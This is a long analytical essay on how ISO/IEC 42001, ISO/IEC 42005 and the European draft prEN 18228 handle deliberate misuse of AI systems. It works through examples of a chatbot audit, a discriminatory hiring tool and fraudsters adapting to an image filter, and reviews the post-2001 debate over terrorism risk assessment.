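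The standard has two controls on reporting harm. One requires a reporting channel for interested parties, who include anyone the company's activities can affect, so a victim of fraud could use it. The other requires a plan for telling users about incidents, but after deliberate misuse the user may well be the culprit, and the people who most need a warning may never have had an account.

Another control, A.3.3, gives staff a way to raise concerns. The guidance recommends confidential or anonymous reporting, protection from reprisals, and investigators with suitable powers. An engineer who discovered that a model gives out dangerous instructions could report it this way, even if the product's managers were unwilling to listen.

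The guidance on societal impacts also mentions national security and misinformation for political gain. A company could record weapons misuse under national security, although the guidance lists these only as examples of what societal impacts "can include".

Auditors check a company partly against its own commitments. If its procedure requires two employees to review suspicious accounts every morning, the auditor can ask for last Tuesday's review. If it has no such procedure, the standard gives the auditor little basis for demanding one, unless the company's risk assessment shows that it needs one. Auditors also examine only samples. EY CertifyPoint, a certification body, states on a certificate it issued to Google under another standard, ISO 9001 for quality management, that the certificate expresses no assurance about the organisation's performance for this reason.

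### More detailed guidance in ISO/IEC 42005

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005), published in May 2025, offers companies guidance on the impact assessment. The guidance is optional, so an auditor cannot refuse a company an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate merely because the company ignored it.

The free preview stops in the introduction, but the table of contents shows a more systematic treatment of misuse. It lists subclauses on thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, intended uses and, directly after, unintended uses. Other subclauses cover system failures together with reasonably foreseeable misuse, and measures to address harms.

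According to the page numbers, the subclause on failures and misuse begins on page 19 and the next subclause begins on the same page, so the two subjects share less than a page in a document of about 40. The subclause on benefits and harms takes up roughly three pages.

techUK, the British technology trade association, describes the guidance as including an analysis of misuse scenarios, and mentions tables that map its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894. A scenario is a better starting point than a bare heading, because somebody has to imagine who does what to whom. According to ISO's proposal form, the drafters of TS 25568, the document on generative AI, planned to build on this process.

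### How a chatbot company could pass its audit

Suppose a company has trained a language model and sells it in two forms. Schools buy a study helper that answers pupils' science questions, and anybody else can sign up for a public chatbot.

Schools have begun to ask suppliers for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so the company puts the study helper in the scope of its management system and leaves the public chatbot out. Its objectives are correct answers, equal treatment of pupils and protection of their data. It also decides to accept any risk it expects to occur less than once in ten years.

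The team then assesses foreseeable misuse. It thinks of pupils who have the helper write their homework or cruel messages about a classmate. One member asks about a pupil who wants to make a nerve agent. Her colleagues agree this would be terrible, but they expect it to happen less than once in ten years. The team records the risk as acceptable, a manager signs the form, and the company spends its money on a filter for insults.

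The auditor finds a written scope, clear criteria, an impact assessment that covers three kinds of misuse, a treatment plan and a signature. She might question whether the estimate of likelihood is realistic, but she would need evidence of her own to overturn it. She cannot reject the criteria themselves, because the standard sets no minimum. The company gets its certificate, although nobody has tested whether the model would help someone make a nerve agent or examined the public chatbot, where an adult planning to make one would probably go.

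The company could have included the public chatbot and declared any substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon unacceptable, however unlikely. The team would then have had to consider adults who deliberately seek such help, and the company could not have accepted that risk without treatment. It would have needed controls and a way to verify that they work, and the auditor could have asked for the test results.

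ISO/IEC 42001 permits both versions. A company has to examine a product for misuse only if the product is within the scope, and has to act on what it finds only if its criteria require it. A customer could see the difference in scope by comparing the two certificates, but would probably have to ask the company for its criteria.

### Which developers hold the certificate

At least three developers of the most capable models hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and they describe its coverage in quite different ways.

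Anthropic (2025) announced in January of that year that Schellman, an accredited certification body, had issued its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Anthropic described this as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing potential risks. The announcement mentions testing that systems behave as intended, but does not mention misuse. An Anthropic help page lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, and sends readers to a separate article about consumer products. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records the certificate without stating its scope.

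Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments lists external certifications separately from its testing with outside experts on topics in its usage policy and from its pre-release model tests. Someone assessing how well its models resist misuse would learn more from the results of those tests than from the certificate.

OpenAI describes the broadest coverage. A single sentence on its *Security & privacy* page states that its management system covers its consumer and business AI products and models, in its roles as both producer and provider. Customers can't use OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table updated in July, to check whether a particular product is covered, because it has columns for security and privacy standards but none for ISO/IEC 42001.

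According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, Google's certification covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app, but the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Announcing the cloud certification in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, Manfra (2024) gave bias, fairness, security and privacy as examples of the risks Google manages. Deliberate misuse was not among them, although some of it could fall under security.

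Two large companies that sell access to AI models have chosen narrower scopes. Microsoft says its certificate covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and customers can get the audit report from its trust portal. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained a certificate for four services in November 2024. Two of them, Textract and Transcribe, extract text from documents and turn speech into text, and are far less useful to a weapon maker than a general chatbot. In AWS's follow-up audit in November 2025, the auditors reported no failure to meet the standard within that scope.

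A customer cannot learn from these descriptions whether an auditor looked at weapons misuse. Some of these companies test for it extensively under their own policies, but they may or may not have included those tests in the certified management system.

### The Commission's objection and the case for certification

The European Commission decided against using ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act. In its FAQ on standards, the Commission explains that European standardisation prefers to rely on international standards, but that they have to fit the law. It found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system the Act requires. It therefore requested a new standard focused on compliance with the Act, which became EN 18286.

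The Commission did not mention misuse as a reason, but the chatbot company shows why the mismatch matters for misuse. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company manages AI to meet objectives it sets for itself, whereas a law has to protect people whether or not the company has made that an objective.

The certificate still has value, because many companies would otherwise have no written assessment of misuse and nobody in charge of it. To conform, top management must assign responsibility for the management system and for reporting on its performance, and any manager who accepts a residual risk must do so explicitly. If a customer later commits a serious crime with the product, investigators can find out whether the company had foreseen it and who accepted the risk. Knowing this may make managers more careful about which risks they accept.

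The standard also helps by requiring repeated checks. The company must carry out internal audits at planned intervals, and its top management must review the results. When the company finds that it has failed to meet a requirement, it must look for the cause and check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. An outside auditor who returns a year later, as Amazon's did, can check whether it followed through. Without such a system, even a well-meaning company might write an excellent misuse assessment for one model and forget to update it for the next.

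A buyer worried about misuse can also ask for the documents behind the certificate. The company must have a written scope, a statement of applicability and an impact assessment, and the standard allows it to share the assessment with interested parties where appropriate. The assessment's pages on foreseeable misuse would show whether the company had considered serious misuse.

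## How does the European draft standard on AI risk management treat deliberate misuse?

prEN 18228 goes further than ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, because its definition of misuse expressly includes deliberate misuse. It is much less clear how hard a company must try to imagine what a determined wrongdoer would do.

### Why Europe wrote its own standard

JTC 21 chose to write a separate text to support the AI Act rather than use ISO/IEC 23894. Adopting the international standard was possible because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, agreements between the European and international standards bodies allow European standards to adopt international ones in full.

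In 2023, the Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), compared the standards that JTC 21 was considering with the requirements of the Act, which was still a proposal. Its *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* found that the international standards covered those requirements only in part, and that JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the gaps. A year later, in a brief on standards for the Act, the JRC argued that international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. It wanted the Act's standards to put risks to individuals first, which it considered a fundamentally different aim.

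Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks them for employers. One customer, a warehouse firm, does not want staff over 50, so it sets the tool to reject everyone who left school before 1994. The tool works as designed and the warehouse firm renews its contract, so the software company's own objectives hardly suffer, but the misuse harms the rejected applicants' right to equal treatment.

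prEN 18228 takes the applicants' side. Its introduction bases the text on product-safety risk management, and most of its risk vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety in standards, and ISO/IEC Guide 63, on the safety of medical devices. The order of its main clauses closely follows ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. ISO 31000, the basis of ISO/IEC 23894, gets a one-page annex. The software company therefore cannot use its own legal costs as the measure of how serious the discrimination is.

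The definition of harm suits deliberate misuse quite well. It covers damage to people's health and any "interference" with their fundamental rights. According to CEN-CENELEC's notes on these terms, an interference need not cause material or immaterial loss, and the person concerned need not know about it. The second point matters because people who misuse a system on purpose usually hide it. Under this definition, a 58-year-old woman whom the hiring filter rejects suffers harm even if she never hears of the filter and finds a better job the next week.

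The draft covers financial loss less clearly. It counts damage to property as harm only when the damage can affect someone's health or fundamental rights. To count lost savings as harm, the company whose voice-copying app helps callers defraud grandparents would have to argue that the loss affects health or the right to property. That argument is easy to make, but the company would have to think of it.

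JTC 21 also narrowed the standard's audience. An older scope, still given in the Slovenian summary on CEN-CENELEC's catalogue page, addresses organisations and individuals that provide AI products, use them or are affected by them. The May 2026 draft is for providers only, so it no longer addresses the warehouse firm, and the software company has to anticipate what the firm might do. The change makes little difference in this case, since an employer that intends to break discrimination law would be very unlikely to follow a voluntary standard. However, the older version might have helped an honest employer with one dishonest manager.

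### The Act's definition and the two notes

The AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of an AI system that does not accord with its intended purpose, but that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The draft copies this almost word for word, but changes "may" to "can" because standards writers reserve "may" for permission. It also adds two notes. The first explains that foreseeable behaviour includes "the behaviour of all types of relevant users". The second, a single sentence, states that reasonably foreseeable misuse "can be intentional or unintentional".

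The term comes from product safety, where it usually describes people who mean no harm. KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a short explanation by the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, traces it to EU machinery law. Under that law, a manufacturer must consider both the use it intends and the use it can expect. The typical case is a worker in a hurry who reaches past a guard to clear a jam. A company that knew the term from machinery might reasonably have doubted whether it covered a customer who sets out to injure somebody.

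The note on intention removes most of that doubt. If the software company wants to follow the standard, it cannot leave the warehouse firm out of its assessment just because the firm acted on purpose. The note binds only those who follow the standard. It cannot change the Act, and a court could still read the legal definition more narrowly or more widely.

But people can misuse a product intentionally without meaning harm. ISO 14971 attaches nearly the same two notes to its own definition, and they make sense in a hospital even when nobody is malicious. A nurse who knowingly reuses a disposable tube because there are no new ones left misuses it intentionally. The hiring company could likewise record only the case of a recruiter who knowingly uses the warehouse tool to choose accountants. It would then have considered intentional misuse but still missed the age filter. Adding words such as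 "including use with the aim of causing harm" to the note would close this gap.

### How much ingenuity is foreseeable?

The word "reasonably" limits what a provider must anticipate, and neither the Act's definition nor the draft's notes say where the limit is. The hiring tool shows how gradual the change can be. An employer might:

- enter a maximum age, if the tool has a field for it
- use a stand-in for age, such as the year an applicant left school
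- train the tool on the records of its best staff, after removing everyone over 40
- send the tool thousands of invented applications to learn which harmless phrases older people tend to use, then reject anyone who uses them

Any provider should foresee that an employer might use the maximum age or the school-leaving year to discriminate, since age discrimination in hiring is common and both methods take a minute. Doctoring the training records takes some planning, but people who work with such tools know about the problem. Inventing applications takes skill and patience, and a provider could argue in good faith that no reasonable person would have expected it. The provider could not argue this for long if a newspaper had described another employer doing it.

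Recital 65 of the AI Act offers some help by describing the misuse that providers should cover as resulting from "readily predictable human behaviour", given the characteristics and use of the particular system. The more obvious the method of misuse, the stronger the applicants' case against the provider. The 2026 amendment on fake intimate images has a sharper test, because its recital on safeguards covers foreseeable ways around them that need no significant technical modification. Under that test, the school-leaving year clearly counts, and the invented applications might too, since the employer uses the tool very often but never alters it. JTC 21 could borrow the idea, but the recital concerns a ban on certain images and does not govern hiring tools.

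A provider should arguably search harder for a misuse that could kill thousands of people than for one that would waste an employer's time. The definition of misuse does not distinguish between them, because it concerns only what people might do. The provider considers the severity of harm later, when it estimates the risk, and by then it has already left out any misuse it considered unforeseeable.

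### Who is a relevant user?

The draft defines a user as a person who interacts with the AI system once it is deployed. It does not require that the person pay for the system, work for the customer or have permission. The warehouse manager who sets the filter and a stranger who logs in with a stolen password are both users. An applicant who uploads a file is probably a user too, since the tool reads what she sends.

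Someone can also exploit the tool's results without using it. Suppose a recruiter sells a list of rejected applicants to a lender that preys on people short of money. The lender never interacts with the tool, so it isn't a user. The note does not exclude the lender, because it only states what foreseeable behaviour "includes", and the Act's wording covers human behaviour in general. But a provider that used the note as a checklist could still overlook the lender.

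"Relevant" is the looser word because CEN-CENELEC's draft does not define it. One provider might count only its customers' recruiters, who are trained and under contract, and treat anyone using a stolen password as a matter for the police. Another might include everyone who could plausibly get access. The second reading fits the standard's purpose better, since applicants suffer the same harm regardless of who sets the filter.

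The draft standard calls a person "affected" if the system harms them directly or indirectly, in its intended use or in reasonably foreseeable misuse, even if they never use it themselves. Providers should also consider both intended use and misuse when identifying vulnerable groups, which the draft defines at length. For a hiring tool, these groups would include older applicants, and a note adds people whose livelihood depends on the system's decisions.

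### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. Much else in the Act depends on this system. The risk assessment helps a provider decide what level of human oversight is "effective" for its product and which properties its data should have (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). If the provider of a hiring tool never considers dishonest employers, the oversight it designs will not account for them.

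The article's wording on misuse is inconsistent. As adopted in 2024, paragraph 2 first requires providers to identify the risks that arise when people use the system for its intended purpose. Providers must then estimate and evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. But the requirement to adopt measures refers only to the risks in the first step, which does not mention misuse. A lawyer for the software company could argue that the company had to assess the age filter but did not have to change it.

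That argument is weak, because paragraph 5 requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks they identified and evaluated under the whole of paragraph 2. It would also be strange to require an assessment that need not lead to any action. The draft standard takes the wider reading. According to its introduction, providers set their criteria for acceptable risk under conditions of misuse as well as intended use. According to a note on testing, the total remaining risk must be acceptable under both.

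The Act limits the duty in two ways that matter for deliberate misuse. First, Article 9 concerns only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. If the warehouse manager throws away older people's applications before anyone scans them, the software company has no duty to stop him. Second, according to recital 65, measures against foreseeable misuse should not require the provider to give the system additional training for that purpose, although the recital encourages such training where appropriate. The hiring company can delete a filter, but for a chatbot, training the model to refuse harmful requests is one of the main safeguards.

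### From hazard to harm

The free sample shows clauses 4 to 12 only as headings, but the method is fairly clear from these, the definitions and Article 9. A provider describes the intended purpose, then reasonably foreseeable misuse, then the characteristics of the system that are relevant to risk. It then looks for hazards and works out how each could lead to harm.

The draft breaks this into a chain of four elements, three of which come from ISO/IEC Guide 51. The fourth, the risk scenario, presumably describes the events that expose people to a hazard, as a "sequence of events" does in ISO 14971.

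| Link in the chain | What it means | The hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The tool can reject people by a detail that reveals their age |
| Risk scenario | The events that lead from the hazard to people's exposure | A manager who wants young staff sets a cut-off at the school-leaving year 1994 |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance in which people are exposed to the hazard | A woman of 58 applies for a job |
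| Harm | Damage to health or interference with a fundamental right | The tool rejects her because of her age |

The European draft improves on the lists in ISO/IEC 23894, which have no obvious place for a malicious customer. In the draft, the customer belongs in the scenario, so the provider has to state who acts and what that person does, as in "a manager sets a cut-off". Separating the hazard from the scenario also helps the provider find measures, because it can remove the filter even though it cannot change what the manager wants.

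The misuse clause, 6.2.2, takes up less than a page (page 34 of the draft), whereas the criteria for acceptable risk take up about four. That leaves no room for a detailed method of thinking like a wrongdoer. Annex A may make up for this. According to the table of contents in DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German and English edition of the draft, the annex contains a table that connects hazards, scenarios, hazardous situations and harms, and it runs to about five pages. A row about a customer with bad intentions would probably help a busy team more than the definition's notes. The annex is informative, so no provider would have to use it.

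### Estimating the risk and deciding what is acceptable

Next, the provider estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The draft treats people's exposure and their chance of avoiding or limiting the harm as part of probability, and it does not require a number for severity.

Suppose 500 employers use the hiring tool and the company expects 2 per cent of them, or ten, to screen out older people. If each of the ten rejects 200 older applicants a year, the tool helps to discriminate against 2,000 people, who cannot avoid it because they don't know about the filter. The draft defines risk in terms of the probability of harm, so the relevant figure is the 2,000 applicants rather than the ten employers. The 2 per cent is the weakest figure in the calculation because it is a guess about other people's intentions.

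The provider then compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. prEN 18228 sets no maximum level of risk, but it is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 about how a company sets its criteria. They must be objective, and the draft defines acceptable risk by reference to "the current values of society", which a company can't choose for itself. One annex covers the evidence for the criteria and another covers fundamental rights.

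The annex on rights could matter a good deal for misuse. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows people to limit under certain conditions. Equal treatment by age is a qualified right, since an employer can sometimes justify an age limit, such as for physically dangerous work. The software company would therefore need a criterion for distinguishing lawful limits from unlawful ones. It is hard to see how a provider could defend any acceptable rate above zero for misuse that violates an absolute right, such as the right not to be tortured.

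How well the criteria protect applicants still depends largely on how the company words them. The company might accept the tool if no more than one customer in a hundred receives a discrimination complaint each year. The tool would probably pass easily, because applicants seldom learn why they were rejected. Or the company might require that no customer can filter by a protected characteristic or an obvious stand-in for one, and test this before release. Both criteria are objective because anyone can check them, but only the second protects the woman of 58.

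ISO 14971 has a separate step in which the maker of a medical device can weigh a remaining risk against the device's medical benefits. The European draft has no heading for such a step. If this means that providers cannot use benefits to justify a risk they would otherwise have to reject, the omission is good for handling misuse, because the people who benefit are usually not the people who are harmed.

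### Choosing controls for a dishonest customer

Clause 9 ranks the possible controls. The order in Article 9 of the Act is to design out the risk as far as technically feasible, then add protective measures for any remaining risk, and then provide information and, where appropriate, training.

For the hiring tool, designing the risk out would mean hiding the school-leaving year and date of birth from the filter. A protective measure could compare rejection rates by age and suspend the ranking when the gap is large. The information for users would be a line in the manual warning employers that age discrimination is illegal.

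The ranking works well for deliberate misuse, perhaps better than for accidents, because a warning does little to stop someone who intends to misuse the system and may even show the warehouse manager which settings to try.

The middle step has a weakness when the customer is the wrongdoer. If the tool detects a large gap between age groups and alerts the customer, the alert goes to whoever caused the gap. Human oversight has the same problem, because the Act assigns oversight of a high-risk system to the organisation that uses it. The only other standard that prEN 18228 incorporates into its requirements is a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. Such measures detect faults in the tool when its user is honest. They would expose the warehouse firm only if some of the alerts and logs reached the software company or an authority.

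### Finding misuse after the sale

Clause 12 covers the period after release, when the provider collects information, reviews it and acts on it. The draft's definition of post-market monitoring refers to experience from the use of the system, but customers have much of that experience, and the warehouse firm will not report its own misuse.

A software company that hosts the tool can check its customers' settings for suspicious cut-offs. Otherwise it has to rely on outside sources, such as court cases, journalists and the public bodies that handle discrimination complaints. The draft helps a little by listing as stakeholders the bodies that enforce fundamental rights.

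What the company finds may also count as a serious incident. Following the Act, the draft defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of several results, including a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Because the definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, it could cover a dishonest employer's misuse of a tool that is working correctly.

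### When a model has no single purpose

Both the Act and the draft define a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Misuse is use that departs from that purpose. The provider sells the hiring tool as a way to find suitable warehouse staff, so using it to reject people for their age is fairly clearly misuse.

A general-purpose model has no such line. If its provider describes it as an assistant for any task, hardly anything counts as misuse when measured against that purpose. A question about toxic chemicals is within the purpose whether a pharmacist or a poisoner asks it, and the two may use identical words and differ only in what they do afterwards.

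The provider could instead declare the model to be for lawful use only. Every criminal use would then correctly count as misuse, but the risk team would not know which crimes to look for. The provider could also list forbidden uses one by one, roughly as companies do in their usage policies. This is more practical, but the list has to come from something other than the intended purpose, such as an analysis of what the model can do.

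Clause 6.2.3 of the draft, on the characteristics of a system that relate to risk, could be a starting point for such an analysis. It is about two pages long, longer than the clause on misuse. A provider could write there that its model gives working instructions in chemistry, then ask who would want them and why. The team would then start from an ability and look for people who might exploit it, rather than the reverse.

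The scope and the whole process of prEN 18228, JTC 21's draft, concern AI systems, not general-purpose models. Its definition of "provider" mentions companies that develop general-purpose models because it copies the Act's definition. The *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, in which the Commission asks the standards bodies to write standards, likewise refers to the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15. A company that builds a hiring tool on top of a general-purpose model can use prEN 18228 for the tool. The model's developer could borrow the method but would have to decide for itself what counts as misuse.

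### Why two neighbouring drafts do not cover the employer

Two other drafts from JTC 21 look relevant to the hiring tool, and neither of them would catch the warehouse firm.

prEN 18283 deals with bias in AI systems. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), it addresses bias that neither the provider nor the deployer intended. That suits a tool that has picked up a prejudice from old hiring records. The warehouse firm is a deployer, and it intends the bias, so its conduct is outside that draft.

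prEN 18282 is about cybersecurity. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), the catalogue entry, gives its full title as "Artificial intelligence - Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems". It supports Article 15 of the Act, which requires high-risk systems to withstand unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The warehouse firm is authorised. It has a contract and a password, and it exploits no weakness in the software.

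The same harm could also come from an attack, for example if a hacker changed the tool's settings so that it rejected older applicants. prEN 18282 would be the natural place to look for protection, but prEN 18228 would also apply because it covers cyber threats as possible hazards or causes of hazards. The software company would have to connect the two assessments, preferably by having the same people read both.

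Jailbreaking can be both misuse and an attack, so it doesn't fit neatly within any one of these drafts. If a recruiter could get around a hiring tool's ban on age criteria by rewording a request, the provider should cover this in the risk assessment under prEN 18228, even if its security team does the testing. Otherwise the risk and security teams may each assume that the other has covered it.

### The enquiry and what may still change

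ETUC reported that JTC 21 finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before opening it to comment. The enquiry began on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months later than originally planned.

National bodies ran their own comment periods. Sweden's ran from 11 May to 1 July, according to SIS's *prEN 18228* (2026), and Finland's from 10 May to 9 July, according to SFS's *prEN 18228* (2026). Anyone who registered with the Finnish service could read and comment on the draft. Germany first issued an English edition in June, then replaced it with a bilingual one and took comments until 11 November. JTC 21's projects are confidential, so objections to the wording on misuse do not normally become public.

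No result of the enquiry has appeared. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue still lists the draft at the stage of submission to enquiry and gives 30 March 2027 as its publication date. A poor result would not necessarily cause a long delay. The quality management draft, prEN 18286, failed its enquiry on both the number of national members in favour and the population-weighted vote. That enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, but the standard was out by July, and the Commission announced its citation in October. If prEN 18228 took as long to go from the German deadline to citation, it would be cited in late July 2027, about four months before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply.

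The drafters could use that time to define "relevant users" or to add an example of a malicious customer to Annex A. They may also be able to put such examples in a technical report containing a checklist for AI risk management, which Portail Qualité lists as work in progress. The report would not be binding, but it could cover deliberate misuse in more detail than clause 6.2.2 has room for.

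## Can a process based on likelihood and severity handle people who adapt?

Under the standards, a company judges a risk mainly by how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. This works well for accidents, because accidents do not adapt to safeguards. But a person who misuses a system on purpose can try another method when a safeguard blocks the first. A company that ignores this may greatly overestimate how much the safeguard reduces the risk.

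Suppose a wedding planner uses a company's image generator to make place cards, and it misspells one guest's name in fifty. If the company adds a spelling check that catches nine errors in ten, the errors fall by nine tenths, because nobody is trying to misspell the names. Fraudsters use the same generator to make pictures of identity cards for opening bank accounts in other people's names. If the company blocks one way of asking for such a picture, some of them will ask in another way.

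The objection is that the company cannot estimate the likelihood of forgeries the way it estimates the likelihood of misspellings. For misspellings, it can measure how often they happen now and reduce that number by the share the check catches. But people choose a forgery method after seeing the safeguard, so the company cannot reuse the number of attempts by each method that it measured beforehand.

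Accident rates can also shift a little when people adapt to a safeguard. The planner may stop proofreading once she knows about the spelling check. But unlike a fraudster looking for requests that the filter will miss, she isn't trying to get errors past the check.

### Two ways to forge an identity card

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Fraudsters can use the generator to make a fake identity card by two routes. On route A, they ask outright for a card with a name and a photograph. On route B, they ask for a blank card, saying it is a film prop, and add the details with ordinary editing software.

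There are ten attempts a year, nine by route A and one by route B. The banks catch most forgeries, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.20 by route A and 0.15 by route B. The expected number of successes is 9 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.15, or 1.95 a year.

The company then adds a filter that blocks most pictures of cards with a name and a photograph, which cuts the success rate of route A to 0.02. The benefit depends on what the nine people on route A do next.

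| Case | Attempts by A | Attempts by B | Expected successes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 9 | 1 | 1.95 | |
| Filter, nobody switches | 9 | 1 | 0.33 | 83% |
| Filter, half of the nine switch | 4.5 | 5.5 | 0.92 | 53% |
| Filter, all nine switch | 0 | 10 | 1.50 | 23% |

A company that assumes the split stays at nine to one will report a reduction of 83 per cent. If everyone moves to route B, the actual reduction is 23 per cent. Each person who switches adds 0.13 expected successes, because their chance of success rises from 0.02 to 0.15.

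Even then the filter does some good, because route B worked less well for fraudsters to begin with. But the filter can increase total harm if each success by route B does more damage. A fraudster can reuse a blank card for several names, so suppose a success by route B costs victims twice as much as one by route A. If we count each route B success double, total harm rises from 2.10 before the filter to 3.00 after everyone has switched, an increase of 43 per cent.

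Adaptation can also help the company. If three of the ten fraudsters give up and the other seven use route B, the expected successes fall to 1.05, a reduction of 46 per cent. The filter is worth having in most of these cases, but the company cannot judge how much it helps from test results alone.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts in the United States argued over the same problem in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Several methods for prioritising the protection of American infrastructure multiplied threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs) and consequence (the damage if it succeeds).

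*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) points out that this formula ignores correlations among its three inputs, and that analysts cannot simply add up the risks it produces or use them to find the best way to spend a defence budget. In the forgers' case, the filter lowers the vulnerability of route A, which also lowers the threat there and raises it on route B, so a company that changes only one number gets the wrong answer. Cox recommended two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence accordingly. For the filter, such a model gives 1.5, because route B is now the better choice for everyone.

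The dispute arose in practice over the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 disease agents by risk. DHS then asked the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, to review the method. The Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reported mathematical mistakes and needlessly complicated models, and raised more basic doubts about how the study represented terrorists' behaviour.

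Five members of the review committee set out those doubts for a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio et al., 2008). They explained that the study used an event tree, a diagram that follows a chain of events from the decision to attack through to the casualties. Experts supplied a probability for each branch, including the terrorists' choice of target and disease, as they would for an earthquake or a reactor failure. The committee proposed three other techniques, all of which calculate what terrorists would do to achieve their aims instead of relying on experts' estimates. In one, the defender invests, the attacker responds to the visible defences, and the defender then reacts with whatever those investments have made available.

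Parnell and colleagues' weakest argument is that an event tree would have made the 2001 attacks look insignificant because the analyst multiplies one small probability after another. Any single scenario described in fine detail should have a low probability. The relevant figure is the sum over all the scenarios, which can be large if the tree is reasonably complete. The more serious fault is that the probabilities are fixed, so they do not change when the defences change.

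DHS (2008) disputed the committee's findings after seeing a draft. The committee had argued that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". DHS answered that its intelligence experts had considered the terrorists' aims and decisions when estimating probabilities, so the estimates already accounted for the adversary's intelligence. It also objected that the committee's models assumed that terrorists always know which choice will do the most damage, although even the US government could not always predict this. A proper model would need data on the consequences that terrorists expect, which nobody had.

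The second objection is a good one, because a forger may never think of the film prop or may wrongly believe that banks reject all edited cards. A model in which every forger finds the best route overstates how much forgers switch routes, and a model with a fixed split understates it.

### Estimates that an attacker can defeat

Two years later, in the journal *Risk Analysis*, Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended the use of probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism. They argued that all probabilities depend on what we currently know, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different in this respect from natural hazards or engineered systems. Brown and Cox (2011) replied with a series of small examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*.

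In one of them, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns of the ranking and chooses the third attack, because the defender may have prepared for the top two and the bottom two seem unlikely to work. The two attacks ranked most likely now have a probability of zero, and any other ranking would have become wrong in the same way. Image companies do not usually publish their rankings, but fraudsters can infer a good deal from what the filter refuses.

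In another example, which doesn't involve a leak, 46 per cent of past type A attacks succeeded, against 11 per cent of type B, so an expert would strengthen the defences against type A. Unlike the attackers, the expert doesn't know that elite members carried out most of the type A attacks and ordinary members nearly all of the type B attacks. Elite members succeeded 50 per cent of the time with type A and 91 per cent with type B. For ordinary members, the rates were 5 per cent and 10 per cent. Both groups therefore do about twice as well with type B, and a defence that pushes them towards it roughly doubles their success rate.

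The figure of 0.15 for route B could mislead the image company in this way. It comes from the one person a year who uses the film prop, and that person may be a beginner. If the nine who switch are skilled with editing software, route B might work for them 30 per cent of the time. The ten attempts would then produce nearly three successes, more than before the filter.

Brown and Cox advised defenders to hedge. In their third example, an attacker can strike one of two ports, A or B. His plan for A has a 30 per cent chance of success, and his plan for B has a 60 per cent chance. Defenders who follow conventional analysis would spend their whole budget on B, but the attacker can investigate B first and will turn to A if he learns that B would fail. Defending only B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while dividing the budget between the ports saves an expected 576,000.

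The image company could also hedge. Suppose that for the same money it could buy a weaker filter that covers both requests and cuts the chance of success on each route to 0.05. If the fraudsters stay split nine to one, the weaker filter leaves 0.50 expected successes, compared with 0.33 for the strong filter on route A. But it leaves 0.50 however the fraudsters divide themselves, whereas the strong filter could leave 1.50. A company that doesn't know what people will do next should probably prefer the weaker filter on both routes.

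Ezell answered in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take account of knowledge that only the attackers have. But they conceded that the usefulness of probabilistic risk assessment "depends on how it is done".

A conventional estimate, such as 1.95 successful forgeries a year, can describe the present situation quite well if the records are good. It goes wrong when someone uses it to predict what a new safeguard will do. The company could avoid the worst of this error by asking experts for a fresh split that assumes the filter is in place. The multiplication would stay the same and its inputs would be more relevant, though the experts might still guess badly.

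The publications within each camp were less independent than their number suggests. Brown and Banks sat on the committee that reviewed the DHS study. Brown then wrote the papers with Cox, and Banks helped to develop one of the rival methods. On the other side, DHS had relied in 2008 on a technical note by Ezell and von Winterfeldt, who went on to write the 2010 defence with three others. This overlap doesn't affect the calculations, but it is a reason for some caution about the claims of what most experts believe.

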